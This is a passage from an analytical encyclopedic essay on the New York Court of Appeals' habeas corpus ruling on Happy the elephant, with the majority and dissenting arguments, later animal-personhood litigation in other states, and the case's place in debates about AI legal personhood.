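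The majority opinion touches on a respectable, non-circular reason for giving the right to every human, but that reason doesn't justify excluding every animal. DiFiore accused Wilson of proposing a "functional intelligence" test that no court could apply to people. If liberty depended on ability, babies and people with severe disabilities would have to qualify for it, and some would fail. Giving the right to anyone who is human avoids this danger. A court could keep that rule and still let some animals qualify in another way.

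DiFiore answered that no court could say which animals the writ should protect, and that trying would do great damage. Wills thought these policy worries were the real basis of the decision and called the legal arguments "half-baked". Although Wills was not neutral, having also filed a brief for Happy, this view seems mostly right. But the majority also made three other arguments, which do not simply assume that the writ is only for humans.

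### Duties and corporations

The majority wrote that legal personhood is "often connected" with the ability to bear duties as well as rights, and that animals can bear no such duties, "neither individually nor collectively".

Wilson thought this confused the holder of a right with whoever owes the corresponding duty. If a landowner has a right that a stranger stay off the land, the stranger has the duty, and the landowner need not owe anything in return. Similarly, the federal law that forbids people to capture eagles puts a duty on people and, in Wilson's view, gives the eagles a right. Not everyone would accept that last step, since people may owe the duty to the public and not to the eagle. But his main point holds, because an infant has rights against adults long before it can owe them anything.

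Fahey had already raised the example of infants and comatose adults in the chimpanzee litigation, and Wills found it striking that the majority did not discuss them. The majority presumably used the word "collectively" to account for them. An infant has no duties, but it belongs to a species that can take them on.

This does not really repair the argument. Infants do not qualify if rights depend on being able to bear duties, and if rights depend instead on belonging to the human species, duties are irrelevant and the argument is still open to Rivera's objection. Nor can the argument rely on infants growing up to have duties, since some never will. Wilson also noted that under social contract theory, which he took to be the source of the idea, some members of a species cannot bind the rest without their consent. Comstock, Donaldson and colleagues (2021), fourteen philosophers who filed a brief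 for Happy, had complained that the chimpanzee rulings relied on incompatible ideas of what a person is, and the same complaint applies to this passage.

The duties argument had also relied partly on a misquotation. In its 2014 ruling on the chimpanzee Tommy, the Third Department cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person as any being capable of "rights and duties". In 2017 NhRP's lawyers found the 1947 edition of Salmond's book in the Library of Congress. Scanned pages in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Notice of Motion for Leave to File Response of Editor-in-Chief* (2017) confirm that Salmond wrote "rights or duties". The dictionary's editor, Bryan Garner, agreed the same day to correct the error. Lo's *What Is A Legal Person?* reports that the eleventh edition has the right wording. DiFiore cited that corrected edition to support the link between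 personhood and duties.

The mistake was real, and correcting it removes one support for the claim that a person must have duties. But Salmond's own view of animals does not help NhRP. On the next page he wrote that beasts are "merely things" and are as incapable of rights as of duties. He reasoned that the law did not recognize their interests. For example, nobody could enforce a trust for a horse or a dog. New York now allows such trusts for pets, so his reason is weaker today.

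NhRP also cited the jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote that someone with rights but no duties is still a person. But *'Persons' Are the Subject of Legal Rights and Duties* quotes a sentence in which Gray, too, defined a person as a subject of "rights and duties". He seems to have meant that persons usually have both but need only one.

Corporations are legal persons even though they are not human. DiFiore thought the comparison with animals failed for three reasons. Corporations are devices through which humans act, they take on duties in exchange for their rights, and they cannot use habeas corpus because nobody can hold them in custody. Rivera agreed that nobody can lock up a corporation, but she used the example to show that the law can create whatever kind of personhood is useful, including for an animal, which, unlike a corporation, has a body.

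Each of them was right about a different point. Corporations show that a legal "person" need not be human and can have some rights without having all of them. They don't support giving Happy a right to liberty in particular. But corporations cannot use habeas corpus because they have no bodies, and that reason doesn't apply to an elephant.

### Release or transfer

The majority's last argument was the immediate-release rule, which had already counted against the chimpanzees. DiFiore took the rule from *Chakwin*, a 1984 Court of Appeals decision. She called the move to a sanctuary a transfer to a confinement "of slightly different form", and treated NhRP's request for it as an implicit admission that Happy had no right to be free.

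The word "slightly" is hard to defend when NhRP was proposing to move Happy from about an acre to a share of 2,300 acres. The law on transfers is also less strict than *Chakwin* suggests. Rivera agreed with Fahey that sending Happy to a sanctuary was more like the move between different kinds of institution that the court had allowed in *Brown* (1961) than the move within one prison that it had refused in *Dawson* (1986). Wilson complained that the majority ignored these cases. DiFiore did cite both, but only in a string of references, without explaining why Happy's case was closer to *Dawson*.

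Wilson has a stronger precedent in cases about children, because a court can hardly release a small child onto the street. In 1724 English judges considered whether they could only set ten-year-old Frances Howland at liberty or could also decide who should have custody of her. They gave her to her uncle, though she was "very unwilling" to go. New York courts later used the writ in custody disputes too. Nobody concludes from these custody decisions that children have no right to liberty. Rivera made much the same point about Happy, who could not simply be released into the Bronx because people had taken her from the wild as a calf.

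The analogy with children is limited because custody cases usually involve adults with competing claims to look after a child, and no sanctuary had a claim to Happy. Wilson's history also includes Mansfield's explanation that he had once granted writs for enslaved men who had been forced into the navy, so that they could go back to serving their masters. Those writs show that habeas corpus could move people from one custody to another without freeing them.

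Wilson wanted the trial judge to weigh the value to Happy, the zoo and society of keeping her there against the value of releasing her. Wills compared this to a brief by Peter Singer and two other utilitarian philosophers, which Wilson had mentioned at oral argument. DiFiore objected that a habeas court asks whether a detention is legal, not where the captive would be "better off". Wilson answered that courts ask that about children. They do, but only because they already accept that a child's interests can override a parent's rights. The judges in Happy's case disagreed about whether an elephant's interests can override an owner's rights.

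Even if DiFiore was right about transfers, her argument would not justify a rule covering every animal. It applies to Happy because she had spent fifty years in captivity and could no longer survive on her own. A healthy wild elephant captured last week could return to the wild, and a court order sending it back would be an order for immediate release.

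## What would have followed from a ruling for Happy, and what has followed from the ruling against her?

The majority also feared the consequences of ruling for Happy. DiFiore wrote that letting her use habeas corpus "would have an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", putting property rights, farming and medical research at risk and casting doubt on keeping pets and using service animals. NhRP said its case was about one elephant and that worries about other animals were irrelevant. DiFiore answered that the court could not "turn a blind eye" to the effects of its own ruling.

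### Would a win have opened the floodgates?

DiFiore predicted an "inevitable flood of petitions" and said judges would have no clear way to decide which species qualified, who could sue on an animal's behalf, what made a confinement unjust, or when release was practical. Some of the zoo's supporters had gone further in their briefs, warning of an end to dairy farming, petitions to free the neighbours' dogs, and children having to answer petitions about their ant farms. Wilson thought these scenarios "hardly deserve a response".

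*When is an animal — or even an AI — a person?* (Torrella 2022), which Vox published a week after the ruling, quotes Steven Wise of NhRP as saying that the other side had "always tried to frighten the courts". But NhRP had sued over three elephants in California the month before, and was planning cases in other states, India and Israel. Torrella sympathised with NhRP but found it easy to imagine that one win would bring petitions for other animals.

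So DiFiore was right to consider the effects beyond Happy's case, but that doesn't mean dairy farmers had much to fear. NhRP was bringing cases for elephants and chimpanzees, and a judge can reject a hopeless petition without a hearing. The threat to medical research was more realistic, since NhRP had already petitioned for two laboratory chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo.

Wilson also looked at what had happened after the famous slavery cases. England had thousands of enslaved people when Mansfield freed James Somerset, but no rush of petitions followed. The next year, only two of them won their freedom in habeas proceedings, both through settlements. *Lemmon* freed eight people and didn't lead to a rush of petitions either. This history is only mildly reassuring, because NhRP had its own lawyers and a declared plan to sue state by state. Wilson made a better argument when he asked whether anyone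 would now regret those rulings if many petitions *had* followed. A large number of petitions burdens the courts, but it doesn't show that the petitions are wrong.

### The dissenters' two tests

Wilson proposed, in effect, a three-stage test. A judge would first ask what the petition showed about the animal, then what it showed about the confinement. Because the zoo had moved to dismiss the case, Wilson took NhRP's evidence as true at both stages. It showed that Happy belonged to a wild and very social species, had recognised herself in a mirror and, in his view, knew that she was alone. It also showed that she had about an acre to live in and had been without a companion since 2006, whereas wild elephants are active for more than 20 hours a day and travel for miles. Wilson thought this was enough to suggest suffering so great that the confinement was unjust, and that Happy should therefore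 have a hearing.

At the hearing, the trial judge would consider the zoo's evidence and weigh the value of keeping Happy against the value of releasing her. Her medical care would count in the zoo's favour, and so would any benefit that the zoo or the public got from having her there. Wilson thought this benefit was "low or nonexistent", because the zoo had decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants. That inference seems weak, because a zoo might stop acquiring elephants for the elephants' sake and still value the ones it has. Wilson's reasoning would also favour a zoo that kept acquiring them.

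DiFiore said this kind of weighing would turn habeas corpus into "a morass of confusing case-by-case inquiries". Wilson replied that judges balance competing interests all the time and are good at limiting how far a new principle extends. In *Greene* (2021), the Court of Appeals had allowed a grandmother who was in danger herself to recover for emotional distress over harm to her grandchild, without giving the same right to everyone who hears about an accident.

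This is a good defence of the weighing, but it doesn't help much with the first stage. Wilson never said how intelligent or social an animal had to be to qualify. As DiFiore put it, one could learn from his opinion only that "elephants qualify, ants do not".

Under Rivera's test, an autonomous animal had a right to be free of a captivity that "serves no purpose other than to degrade life". She described autonomous animals as those that have advanced cognitive skills, direct their own behaviour, are aware of death and can grieve. DiFiore objected that Rivera had not defined "autonomy" and that the word could cover "a vast number of species".

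Rivera answered that the majority had overlooked the long list of elephant abilities in Tuitt's opinion. But Tuitt had taken that list from NhRP's case. It has about twenty items, including autonomy itself, and nothing in it shows which of them an animal must have. Torrella worried instead that freeing only the animals with the best evidence of self-awareness could strengthen the belief that cleverer animals deserve more protection. This concern applies to NhRP's approach as well as to Rivera's.

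### A dog, a pig, a dolphin and an elephant in a park

DiFiore asked what the dissenters would do about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens. They gave only part of an answer.

A pet dog would fail both tests. Wilson wrote that a domestic animal could not make a strong enough case for a hearing, because generations of breeding have suited it to living with people and "domestication implies confinement". Rivera also set apart dogs, cats, horses, chickens and hamsters, which people have bred for thousands of years and which now live "at times comfortably" among humans.

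Pigs are a harder case. Wilson's reasoning would exclude them too, since they are domestic animals, but being bred to live near people does not fit them to live in crates too narrow to turn round in. If the question is how a particular confinement affects a particular animal, a sow in such a crate might have a stronger claim than Happy did. DiFiore called the dissenters' line between wild and domestic animals "divorced from practical reality", and pointed out that people routinely keep pigs and chickens in conditions "far more restrictive" than Happy's.

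Her objection to the line is convincing. Wilson could have dropped it and relied on his third stage, because society gets food from pigs and got very little from confining Happy. A pig farmer might well win on that basis, and might also win under Rivera's test, since raising pigs for food has a purpose. But the farmer would first have to go through a hearing, and Wilson had assured the majority that Happy's case would not lead to such hearings.

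Dolphins are wild animals, so a line between wild and domestic animals would not protect the people who keep them. If experts gave evidence about dolphins similar to what NhRP's witnesses gave about elephants, Wilson would probably order a hearing, and Rivera might order a release if the dolphin had somewhere suitable to go. The reason for keeping the dolphin would matter to both of them. Rivera objected especially to captivity for entertainment, so a dolphin that performs in shows would presumably have a stronger claim than one in a research programme.

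The two dissenters might disagree about an elephant in a large park. Wilson said that a win for Happy would not mean a win for the elephants at the San Diego Zoo's 1,800-acre safari park, who live with other elephants. Rivera wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage" and that captivity harms an autonomous animal simply by restricting her. On that view, more space and company would not defeat the claim. Yet Rivera wanted to send Happy to a 2,300-acre sanctuary, where she would still be captive. The main difference between the two places seems to be that the park exists partly to show elephants to visitors, which has to do with its operators' purpose and not the elephant's autonomy.

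The majority's fears therefore apply more to Rivera's test, which could have covered almost any elephant in a zoo, than to Wilson's, which would have depended heavily on the facts of each case.

### Courts or the legislature?

DiFiore accepted that courts "ultimately define the scope" of habeas corpus, but wrote that using the writ to extend legal personhood beyond living humans was "not a matter for the courts". She wrote that people who wanted better protection for animals should talk to the legislature.

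DiFiore listed the laws the legislature had already passed to protect animals. New York punishes cruelty, neglect, abandonment and animal fighting, and requires vets to report suspected cruelty. It regulates pet dealers and the keeping of wild animals. Judges in divorce cases may consider what is best for a pet. The state bans most ivory sales, and a 2017 law bans the use of elephants in entertainment acts, except at accredited zoos and wildlife sanctuaries. One of the laws she listed defines an animal as any living creature "except a human being". DiFiore thought these laws showed that the legislature took animals seriously but had never regarded them as persons.

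Wilson drew the opposite lesson from the law about vets. A vet must now report suspected abuse of an animal, just as a paediatrician must report suspected abuse of a child, and he took this as a sign of changing values that the common law should follow. He also mentioned the Ringling Brothers circus, which had given up its elephants, then closed, and in May 2022 announced that it would return without any animals.

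The dissenters mainly replied that New York judges had often changed the common law without waiting for a statute. Wilson's best-known example was *MacPherson v Buick* (1916). Under the old rule, a driver hurt by a defective car generally could not sue the manufacturer unless he had dealt with it directly. Judge Benjamin Cardozo changed the rule, writing that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel. Wilson added that the judges who freed enslaved people could also have said that the decision belonged to the legislature.

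But legislators who dislike a new rule about car manufacturers, like the one in *MacPherson*, can change it by statute, whereas they have no power to cut back the writ of habeas corpus. A ruling for Happy would therefore have been much harder to undo, which is a good reason for judges to be cautious. Wilson mentioned this difference only in passing. It also creates a problem for DiFiore, because if the legislature cannot narrow the writ, its definition of "animal" in a cruelty law is poor evidence of who may use it.

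*Elephant Habeas* (2022), a post on the lawyer's blog Letters Blogatory, objected on democratic grounds that campaigners who could not persuade their fellow citizens to ban elephants from zoos should not ask a court to do it for them by pretending that the elephant was suing. It added that the elephant would never disagree with its lawyers. This last point proves too much, because it would also count against suits brought on behalf of babies. The rest has some force, because when the legislature considered captive elephants in 2017, it chose to exempt accredited zoos like Happy's.

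Wilson thought a trial judge was better placed than a legislature to sort through conflicting evidence about a particular elephant. He was surely right that a judge was better placed to decide whether Happy should move to California, but legislators are at least as well placed to decide which species should have a right to liberty.

### After the ruling

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) asked the Court of Appeals to rehear the case. In announcing the request, it called the decision "arbitrary and irrational" and said it had "grave implications for illegally confined human beings". The zoo's lawyers, opposing the request in *The Non Human Rights Project. Inc v. Breheny*, said NhRP had already moved on and would use the dissents as "ammunition elsewhere". The court refused on 13 December 2022 in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., etc. v James J. Breheny, etc* (2022). Apart from the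 formalities, the decision reads only "Motion for reargument denied." NhRP said it was not surprised, because the court had not granted such a request since 2018.

Chief Judge DiFiore announced her departure on 11 July 2022, less than a month after the ruling, according to Russell and Mann. Wilson succeeded her in April 2023. His appointment did not change the law, because the Chief Judge has only one vote in seven and the 2022 decision still binds New York's lower courts.

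NhRP relied mainly on Wilson's and Rivera's dissents in Happy's case, and on an earlier opinion by Fahey, when it asked the Colorado Supreme Court to release five elderly African elephants: Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six justices who took part ruled against it. They quoted DiFiore's statement in Happy's case that humans have the right to liberty "because they are humans", and noted that every habeas petition NhRP had filed for an animal had failed.

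But the Colorado decision relied on DiFiore's ruling only secondarily. In Colorado a statute defines the right to habeas corpus, and the justices decided the case on the statute's use of the word "person". They thought legislators would have plainly included animals if they had meant to. According to Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights*, they also agreed with the trial judge that the legislature was the best place to seek rights for animals. After interpreting the statute, they added that NhRP would have lost under the common law too.

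The justices read "person" in the statute to mean human beings, which is odd because Colorado's general definition of the word includes corporations and any "other legal entity". Their reading is probably sensible, since nobody can imprison a corporation, but the definition alone doesn't establish it.

The trial judge had also differed from Tuitt on whether NhRP could bring the case. He held that NhRP had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants, though he accepted, for the purpose of the motion to dismiss, that they would be better off in a sanctuary. Kimba died in 2026 after more than forty years in captivity, according to *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant* (Holt, 2026).

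In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a petition that NhRP had brought for seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo.

A case in Hawaii over Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, has gone further. NhRP's petition described their lives as "a succession of boring and frustrating days", according to Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026). A trial court dismissed the petition in 2024 because it thought habeas corpus was only for humans. On 28 January 2026 the state's Intermediate Court of Appeals agreed that elephants are not "persons" under Hawaii's habeas statute, in a short unpublished decision, Hiraoka's *Summary Disposition Order* (2026).

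In June the Hawaii Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Its *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) provided for oral argument but did not indicate the justices' view of the claim. In July the Hawaii Veterinary Medical Association and the American Veterinary Medical Association asked to file a brief supporting the zoo (*Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief*, 2026). The American association had also filed a brief in Happy's case.

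Campaigners have also sought legislation. In September 2023 the city council of Ojai, California, passed an ordinance recognising elephants' right to bodily liberty. Ojai has no zoo, so this was mostly symbolic. Members of the New York City Council proposed a ban on keeping elephants in captivity, which would have had much more effect and would not have required anyone to decide whether an elephant is a person. However, Patty was still at the Bronx Zoo in September 2026.

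### The litigation in debates about AI

A few days before Happy lost, Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he said its language model LaMDA was sentient. Several commentators discussed the two stories together. Torrella reported that experts did not think LaMDA was sentient, and suggested only that freeing an elephant might one day make concern for AI "just a little less foreign". Jowitt (2022), in *The legal question of who is a person approaches reckoning*, treated Happy and AI as raising the same unsettled question of who counts as a person. The South China Morning Post opinion piece *Would Google's LaMDA say Happy the elephant is a person?* observed that people seemed more interested in rights for a sentient AI than in rights for animals.

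Legal scholars writing about AI have also used the chimpanzee cases. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) cites the Third Department's ruling on Tommy, but not Happy's case, as evidence that the law is reluctant to look beyond the human species. It concludes that states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes Justice Jaffe's remark in the case of Hercules and Leo that there is no "in-between" position of personhood, to show that the law divides the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. It argues that some future AI systems will be hard to treat as objects. Happy's case suggests that the division is less tidy than Jaffe thought, because DiFiore held that animals are not persons but also wrote that the law does not treat them as the equivalent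 of "things".
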